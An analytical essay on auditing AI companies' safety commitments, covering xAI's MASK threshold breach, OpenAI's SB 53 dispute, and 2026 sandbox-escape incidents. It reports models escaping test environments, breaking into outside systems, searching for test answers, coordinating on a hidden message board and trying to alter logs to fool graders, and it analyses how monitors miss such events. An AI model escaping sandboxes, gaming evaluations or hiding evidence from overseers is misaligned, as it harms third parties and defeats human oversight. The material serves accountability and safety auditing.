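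The *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more recent evidence, up to June 3, 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. It draws on news reports and outside test results as well as the companies' own publications, so a company had less control over its grade than in the White House study.

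Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The institute also sent the companies 35 questions on subjects they often don't write about publicly, such as outside testing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Their answers filled some gaps, but the institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies also earn some credit just for replying, which is one of the 37 indicators.

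Companies can also draw criticism by disclosing more. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it indicated that some of this testing finished only after broad internal use had begun. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess these risks earlier. A company that disclosed nothing about the timing would have avoided this criticism, but it might still have received a low grade.

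### When a company changes its promise

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it says so publicly and the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase.

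This is among the index's better-supported findings, because anyone can compare two dated versions of a policy without seeing a company's internal records. It also shows a weakness in any audit that uses only the current version. A company that doesn't intend to pause could delete its promise to do so, and it would then look more consistent in the audit without being any safer.

Some of these changes can be defended on the grounds that if one company pauses while less careful competitors continue, the pause might not reduce the overall risk. The reviewers answer that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, since each company can use the others as a reason to continue. Both arguments are plausible, and evidence about whether companies keep their promises can't settle which promises they should make.

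### How the panel affects the grades

Seven experts graded the companies, each covering only the areas they knew well. The institute gave them written standards but no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could give the most weight to a company's published policy and another to its record. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. It kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

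The reviewers' comments show some inconsistency. Several companies had reversed earlier bans on military work, but the reviewers explicitly counted this against only Anthropic. They also disagreed about companies with no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the clean record.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who are very concerned about advanced AI. Their concern probably lowers the grades more than it changes how the companies rank. A reviewer who thinks nobody has an adequate plan for controlling highly capable AI will grade every company poorly in that area, and none got better than a D+ there. The large gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more reliable than the difference between a C and a D.

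Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safeguards. That could justify different safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

The evidence can also be out of date. The sheets the institute gave the panel cite xAI's August 2025 framework, although xAI had published a new version that December. Both versions had the same main risk thresholds, so this probably made little difference to xAI's grade.

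### A coding model above xAI's own limit

That August framework led to an unusually clear case of a company appearing to break its own rule. On August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy its models only if their dishonesty rate was less than 1 in 2 on MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the company's new coding model. xAI released the model anyway. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out the conflict with the company's policy in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), and The Information later reported that the release had violated the policy.

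xAI didn't mention the threshold in the model card. It said the result was not a serious concern, because the model was for coding and it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But the same document says that the model *can* serve as a general-purpose chatbot, which is why xAI ran the test.

The framework's last section leaves some room for exceptions where the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks found by a benchmark. xAI could have argued that this covered a coding model, but it didn't cite the passage. The section's example is a release to trusted parties for cyberdefense, while Grok Code Fast 1 was available to the public. The release clearly exceeded the numerical limit, but whether it broke the policy as a whole depends on how broadly one reads the exception.

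### Why outsiders could see it

xAI had committed itself to a number on a named public test, made that number a condition of deployment, and then published a result that didn't meet it. The promise also concerned the model's behavior, which outsiders can test for themselves. If xAI had left the result out, other researchers could have run MASK on the model, although a different setup might have given a somewhat different rate.

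The same framework contains a promise that is much harder to check. It requires xAI's models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed internally with a biosecurity organization. The model card reports that Grok Code Fast 1 answered none of a broader set of harmful requests, but it gives no result for the restricted questions. xAI may well have met the limit, but outsiders can't tell, and AI Lab Watch noted that the company hadn't said whether it did.

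Most companies' promises are more like the second one. The Future of Life Institute found that safety frameworks rarely use numerical thresholds. There is also little public evidence of whether companies keep promises about security or about who can stop a launch. The xAI case is therefore poor evidence that xAI breaks its promises more often than its competitors do. A company with a vaguer rule could have released the same model without anyone being able to show that it broke the rule.

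Meeting the limit also would not have shown that the model was safe. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK mostly measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A model with such goals might behave honestly in the test so that the company would deploy it.

xAI's (2025) updated framework, dated December 30, kept the limit of 1 in 2. By April 2026, xAI was using a modified version of MASK in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which makes the results harder to compare with a limit set on the original. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 no longer mentions MASK or sets a numerical limit on dishonesty. It allows a release if xAI judges the risks acceptable after considering all the evidence. If xAI released another model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, outsiders would probably need the company's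 internal records to tell whether it had followed its policy.

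## The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards and California's SB 53

In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own dishonesty limit. California had no law at the time requiring AI companies to follow their safety frameworks. The next month, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026.

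### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. In the framework, the company must explain how it handles ten subjects, including the risks of using its models internally, but it sets its own rules. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

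With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. It sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

Under SB 53, the company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it is following its framework. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a company that breaks its framework because of a sincere misreading.

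The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The clause and the February allegation

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but couldn't rule it out.

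A table in the framework lists the risks at each level in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes while the company's own staff are using it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

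The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI denied the allegation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI had already called the clause's wording ambiguous in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

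### Testing both readings against the text

The critics read the safeguards column literally. OpenAI wrote conditions into that column where it wanted them. For example, the safeguards against misuse by customers apply to external deployment, and those against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment. The column contains no condition about autonomy.

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where the risk is that a model with long-range autonomy could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, leaving the company unable to track other risks. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by working out how a risk could arise in a particular deployment. OpenAI therefore plausibly meant that if this risk can't arise without autonomy, a model without autonomy doesn't need safeguards against it.

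But Appendix C.2 makes this reading hard to defend. It lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that it meets the misalignment standard, including the claim that the model lacks autonomous capability. That would be an odd way to meet the standard if the standard applied only to autonomous models.

The framework separately provides for a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and a High capability in *any* category. If the cybersecurity clause also depends on autonomy, it adds almost nothing to that provision. This argument is weaker because OpenAI describes the provision only as a potential response.

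The critics' reading therefore fits the text better. The best evidence on whether the text is ambiguous would come from people who read it before either side had something to gain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards but found the role of long-range autonomy unclear. It also described cyber capability as the only clear trigger. The text was therefore confusing even before the dispute, though this reviewer still leaned toward the critics' interpretation.

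### Who has to prove what about autonomy

In practice, the two readings differ mainly over the burden of proof. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the standard by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The appendix suggests using evaluations of long-range autonomy to show this, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust ones and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks.

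The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours. But the simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones, and the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by Irregular, an AI security company.

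OpenAI could also have tried to meet the standard through monitoring. It was monitoring all internal use of Codex that ran on its standard software, and thought the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. But the monitoring wasn't in real time, and OpenAI conceded that it wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. If the critics' interpretation of the standard is right, it is hard to see how OpenAI met it.

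The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI fell short even under its own reading of its framework. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, and Mowshowitz thinks it should have treated autonomy the same way. This is a good argument about how a careful company should behave, but it is weaker evidence of a breach because the framework has no such rule for autonomy.

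The possible readings lead to different verdicts on the same facts:

| When a model with High cyber capability needs the misalignment safeguards | Were they required for GPT-5.3-Codex? |
|---|---|
| Always | Yes |
| Unless OpenAI can rule out long-range autonomy | Probably |
| Only if it has demonstrated long-range autonomy | No |

More data about how the model or the company behaved wouldn't settle which row is correct. An auditor needs to know what a policy requires before measuring the gap between the policy and the company's practice. The auditor could set aside a vague clause as untestable, as Mittal did with models' vague rules, but that would reward companies for writing vaguely.

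Another problem is that OpenAI wrote the clause, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. It published its interpretation nearly ten months after the framework, in the same document that introduced the model. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI made up the interpretation to suit the release, but an explanation from before the release would have been much more convincing. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships. The point is correct, although Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, which is one side of the dispute.

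The dispute also affects what SB 53 required OpenAI to do next. If its note only explained what the clause had always meant, the framework hadn't changed. If the note narrowed the clause, that may have been a material change, in which case OpenAI would have had 30 days to publish a modified framework and justify the change.

### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet, and searched for the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion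 days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the incident revived the February dispute. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models in the incident had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

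OpenAI's February defense would be much harder to make for these models. But the escape doesn't show that OpenAI had no misalignment safeguards in July, since it may have had some that failed. It also doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had long-range autonomy in February.

The incident also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's higher danger level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Johnston thought the incident fit a plain reading of this definition, but acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this and promised a technical report after its review.

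SB 53, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, is also ambiguous about whether this incident qualifies. KQED concluded that it did not. That seems right for most types of reportable incident, which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It exempts deception during evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, which is not obviously the same behavior. It is also unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or just broke out.

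In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law and extend it to models still in training, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Those changes might make future incidents easier to regulate, but they are irrelevant to whether OpenAI followed its framework in February.

### The September allegation

OpenAI published a second policy document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) described it as the document that SB 53 requires.

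That makes it less clear which promises were legally binding in February. Nolan's February article treats the Preparedness Framework as binding, while the July article calls it voluntary. SB 53 had required a published framework since January, so the Preparedness Framework was probably the binding one unless OpenAI had published another. Gallagher describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which wrote a thinner document to comply with the law and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. An auditor therefore has to establish which document applies before interpreting it.

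The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini found no risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

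OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

This allegation is easier to check than February's, because anyone can search a system card for a risk tier. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it doesn't seem to have followed the framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may still have broken the law, which requires a public summary of the results of catastrophic risk assessments under the framework.

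OpenAI's best defense is probably that its Preparedness assessments are the required assessments under different headings. That could work for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it is less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. The 2025 version lists some related abilities for further research, such as undermining safeguards. The framework also lacks an assessment of harmful manipulation, but that may fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Loss of control is harder to exclude, because the definition specifically includes a model evading its developer's control.

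As of mid-September 2026, nobody had established a breach in either case. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. News reports up to September described no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53. In a lawsuit, the state could seek the records that OpenAI says it keeps of its safety advisers' decisions and reasoning. These might show how OpenAI understood the misalignment clause before it had GPT-5.3-Codex to release. A court could then decide what the clause requires.

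## Checking stated test conditions against logs

In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests, the prompt told Claude that its environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines it used had a live connection. Irregular, an outside security company, had built the environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which noticed it until late July. By then, Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems in four incidents, the earliest in January.

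### Three searches in two months

Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. It began on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three of the four incidents by July 24. The review covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. The two victims it had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the incidents could easily have stayed hidden for longer.

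To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents for this search, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. In that set, it found the fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In the January run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, realized that the task was now impossible, and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside party's machine and read someone's personal information. Anthropic finds this incident less worrying than the others because the model tried to stop. But the failure of oversight looks at least as bad as in the others, since a transcript with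 eight attempts to quit went unnoticed for at least six months.

Routine monitoring was unlikely to catch any of this. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its coverage was weakest for tests in outside partners' environments.

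Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The four incidents involved seven runs. If a company reviews a random 1% of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to about 52%, and the reviewer still has to recognize the incident in the transcript.

The last search covered about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training exercises, and the logs of helper agents. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

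### What the large scan could miss

The first stage depended on internet access leaving a visible sign in the transcript, which it may not always do. For example, a command that installs a program by name can contact an outside server without any address appearing in the text. Web addresses are also common in code and documentation, so a filter that escalated only 2% of transcripts presumably matched something narrower than any web address. A narrower filter leaves fewer transcripts to review but misses more. Records of network traffic would be more direct evidence than transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed both more thoroughly.

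In the second stage, the risk was that Claude would read about a real attack and believe it was simulated. One of Anthropic's offline monitors made that mistake with the Mythos 5 transcript. The large scan found the Mythos 5 incident, so its reviewer didn't make the same mistake there, but it might still have missed a less dramatic one.

Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the scan works. A scan that catches half of all incidents would find four out of four about 6% of the time. These four also weren't a fair test, because they all came from one partner's environments and Anthropic already knew about them. A better test would be to plant invented transcripts of many kinds of incident among real transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

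The scan apparently also left out tests that other organizations ran on their own systems. Its results don't include Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project during UK AISI's test, though that attack was surely of similar severity.

Even a perfect search for incidents would not show how often the stated condition was false. Whenever the prompt ruled out internet access but the connection was open, the prompt was wrong, even if the model never used the connection. Anthropic's published results count the runs in which models did serious harm. Its monitors also found that models in recent internal evaluations had used various misconfigurations without compromising any outside system. An auditor of the test conditions would want to know about all these cases, because the next model to find the same opening might do more with it.

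### False alarms in 481 million transcripts

Any search this large will flag harmless transcripts. Suppose a detector does so only once in every thousand:

false alarms = transcripts searched × false-alarm rate

481,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 481,000

If the detector also caught all seven of the known runs, about one alarm in 69,000 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. To get only seven false alarms, the detector could wrongly flag only one in every 69 million transcripts.

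This is a reason to search in two stages. If the second stage checks only 9.2 million transcripts and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 9,200 false alarms. Reviewing those would take about 770 hours, which a small team could manage in a few weeks.

However, that calculation assumes that the first stage removes the same proportion of false alarms as of transcripts overall, which it may not. A reviewer looking for attacks on real systems is most likely to be confused by transcripts full of realistic web addresses, and the first stage keeps those. In the worst case, all 481,000 false alarms would be among the 9.2 million escalated transcripts, and the first stage would save computing time but no human time. Anthropic's account of the scan doesn't give an error rate for either stage, or the number of transcripts that people had to check after Claude.

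Frequent alarms also make people more likely to dismiss a real one. Anthropic had a related problem by spring 2026. It was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed ones as false positives.

The share of alarms that are real depends as much on the number of real incidents as on the detector. UK AISI had only 122 runs to review after its incident, and 10 of them contained unsanctioned actions. The same detector would raise about 0.1 false alarms in those runs, so nearly every alarm would be real. With so few runs, experts could also analyze runs by hand alongside an automated scan.

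### Collecting the logs and recognizing an incident

A log search can fail because the relevant transcript isn't in the collection, or because the reviewer doesn't recognize what it contains. The two failures multiply:

share of incidents found = share in the searched logs × share recognized there

Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents now known. It missed the January incident because that transcript was not in the collection it searched, so a better reviewer would have missed it too.

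A company can find missing sets of transcripts by comparing its list of collected transcripts with the records of the servers that host the model. Every run has to call the model, so those servers should have a record of it, even when the test takes place on a partner's machines. The comparison doesn't require understanding the transcripts. Something like this comparison happened by accident in August, when preparing files for an outside investigator exposed a gap that Anthropic's own search had left.

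Reviewers need the written test conditions as well as the log to recognize when something is wrong. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so a search for signs of access would have flagged normal use in every run that went online. In Anthropic's tests, the same signs would have been enough to show a problem, because the prompt ruled out internet access.

The model also must not be able to edit the logs. In the technical report on its Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders wouldn't notice cheating. OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs that its graders or monitors saw, but that will be harder to guarantee as models get better at hiding what they've done. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

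### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In OpenAI's incident, unlike Anthropic's, the test environment had no direct internet connection. The models reached the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. It was therefore roughly accurate to describe the environment as isolated when the tests were set up, but the models' actions made that description false.

OpenAI intentionally switched off the safety filters for the tests. It also ran the tests without its products' standing instructions to stay within bounds and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the tests' scope by more than 99%.

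Some of the monitoring was still on, and it worked better than the outcome suggests:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
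| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the server's accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. So OpenAI had at least three warnings before the intrusion. It had the right logs and had recognized that something unusual was happening, but it misjudged how serious the problem was.

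OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The responders in June had already worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but that information apparently didn't reach the people who could have stopped the testing.

The June decision is easier to understand because a company that asks models to hack things expects suspicious network activity, and most of it will be harmless. The July decision is harder to defend because by then OpenAI knew that the agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure, and it restarted the evaluations two days later.

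OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning traces didn't help because it had focused on staff using models for coding rather than on research tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That claim deserves some caution, since the company improved its methods when it already knew what to look for. An alert would also have made no difference if staff had again decided to continue.

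A new rule addresses that problem more directly by requiring OpenAI's staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the evaluation continued by default. Under the new rule, it would probably have been paused if the alert had counted as severe. Whether staff keep following the rule depends on the false-alarm rate. If OpenAI monitored a million runs a day and one in 100,000 set off a false severe alert, staff would have to investigate ten a day and would be under pressure to dismiss each one quickly.

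OpenAI finally identified its own role by comparing records with Hugging Face. Neither company's logs had been enough to reveal the connection, but the combined logs revealed it within hours. On July 17, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which had also found the name of OpenAI's package server.

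### Detection at the UK institute

UK AISI's written condition on internet access matched the configuration, but the institute wrongly assumed that open access was still safe with more capable models. It says it accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

The institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. But the harmful behavior had begun on July 25. Monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner, but the institute had none. In August, it said it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behavior that it had missed.

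### Testing a condition before relying on it

Testing a stated condition directly is usually much easier than searching transcripts for the consequences of its being false. One attempt to load a public web page from Irregular's test machines before the first run would probably have exposed the open connection. False alarms hardly matter in direct tests because there are only a few environments to check, rather than millions of transcripts.

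Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, with the internet disconnected. The escape trial is meant for cases like OpenAI's, where a simple connection test would have found nothing wrong. The trial can't guarantee much, because a model that fails to find a way out may still find one during thousands of real runs. Anthropic has therefore also built a live classifier that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person.

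Under Anthropic's new guidance, evaluators should also write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access." This small change is sensible because the old sentence misleads the model if the configuration is wrong, while the new instruction still applies.

Evaluators also tend to assume that a task has a permitted solution, which is worth testing just as internet access is. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may just be very hard, but the pattern fits the January incident at Anthropic and some of the runs at UK AISI, where agents also faced tasks that were, or seemed to be, impossible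 within the rules. Anthropic now tells evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle.

### METR's investigation

In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

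Access to other transcripts is especially valuable because an investigator who saw only the known incidents could judge Anthropic's explanation of them but not whether the company had missed any. METR could check how Anthropic assembled the 481 million transcripts, what its filter excluded, and how many test runs had an open connection.

METR's earlier work at OpenAI had a narrower scope. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company, focusing on the period from July 7 to 13. Redwood Research notes that the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or the earlier incidents during training. It therefore wasn't designed to judge the June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue.

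METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the Anthropic incidents yet. Its list of updates contained none in late November 2026, but this isn't conclusive because the list also omits the report on OpenAI.

When findings are published, readers may not see all the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about a different subject, how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where they depended on redacted material. The incident transcripts probably contain fewer trade secrets, but Anthropic has already withheld most of them to protect the organizations its models attacked.

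## Which model tests can be used on companies

Researchers test AI models by comparing their statements, rerunning them on edited evidence and reading their activations. An investigator inside an AI company could try a version of each test on the company, but people can coordinate their answers and remember earlier tests.

### Statements to different audiences

A consistency check needs two statements that should agree. Companies produce many, including successive safety frameworks, interviews, reports to regulators and answers to evaluators.

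Anyone can compare published versions of a framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, has an August and a November version. The November table of contents adds a changelog and a section on reports about the risks of using models internally. It no longer lists a section on whether safeguards are effective. If a real company made that last change, an auditor would have to check whether the company had dropped the subject or moved it elsewhere.

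The auditor would also want to know why the text changed. California enacted SB 53 between the two versions. A key in the November version shows which passages derive from that law, which derive from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and which derive from neither. An addition may therefore reflect a new legal duty more than a change of mind.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences about the same thing is more revealing. Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of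 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

These versions don't contradict each other, since a best guess just under 2 fits both. Hopkins and colleagues, who labeled models' lies by looking for contradictions, would probably not have counted this as a lie. But the public version sounded more certain, and the difference mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

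Agreement between a company's statements is weaker evidence than agreement between a model's answers in separate conversations, because a company can have the same lawyer approve both statements, while a model usually has no access to its other answer. Reports to regulators have the advantage that a false statement in them may be illegal. But California keeps companies' summaries of their internal-use assessments confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what the companies say in public.

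Interviewing staff separately makes it harder for them to coordinate their answers. An auditor could ask five people who has the authority to stop a launch and when someone last used it. The questions need to be specific. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Brinsa points out that these are answers to different questions. METR (2026) had already found an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

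Interviews are more useful alongside documents that the company wrote before anyone questioned it. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. If an old planning document and a new interview give different explanations for why a safeguard was late, the document is probably more reliable, because its writer had less reason to prepare a defense.

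A changed statement can also be a good sign. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a company risk report that corrected an earlier one. An audit that counted every change against a company would discourage such corrections.

### Drills and unannounced inspections

Replays of Claude Mythos 5 showed that new evidence could change what the model wrote without changing how often it attacked. Researchers can't replay a company's launch decision with one memo changed, because they can't restore the earlier circumstances or erase the managers' memories. The next launch isn't a second run of the same decision, because the model, the competitors and the managers' experience will have changed.

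Smaller decisions come up often enough to test, such as whether OpenAI's staff obey the company's new rule on pausing after severe alerts. An auditor could send realistic fake alerts, some in quiet weeks and some just before a launch, and compare how often staff pause to see whether commercial pressure changes their conduct.

The auditor would need many drills, though. Suppose staff pause 90% of the time in quiet weeks and 60% before a launch. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the auditor would need roughly 30 to 40 drills in quiet weeks and as many before launches. At one drill a month, that would take at least five years. More frequent drills would teach staff to recognize them, and might make staff quicker to dismiss real alerts.

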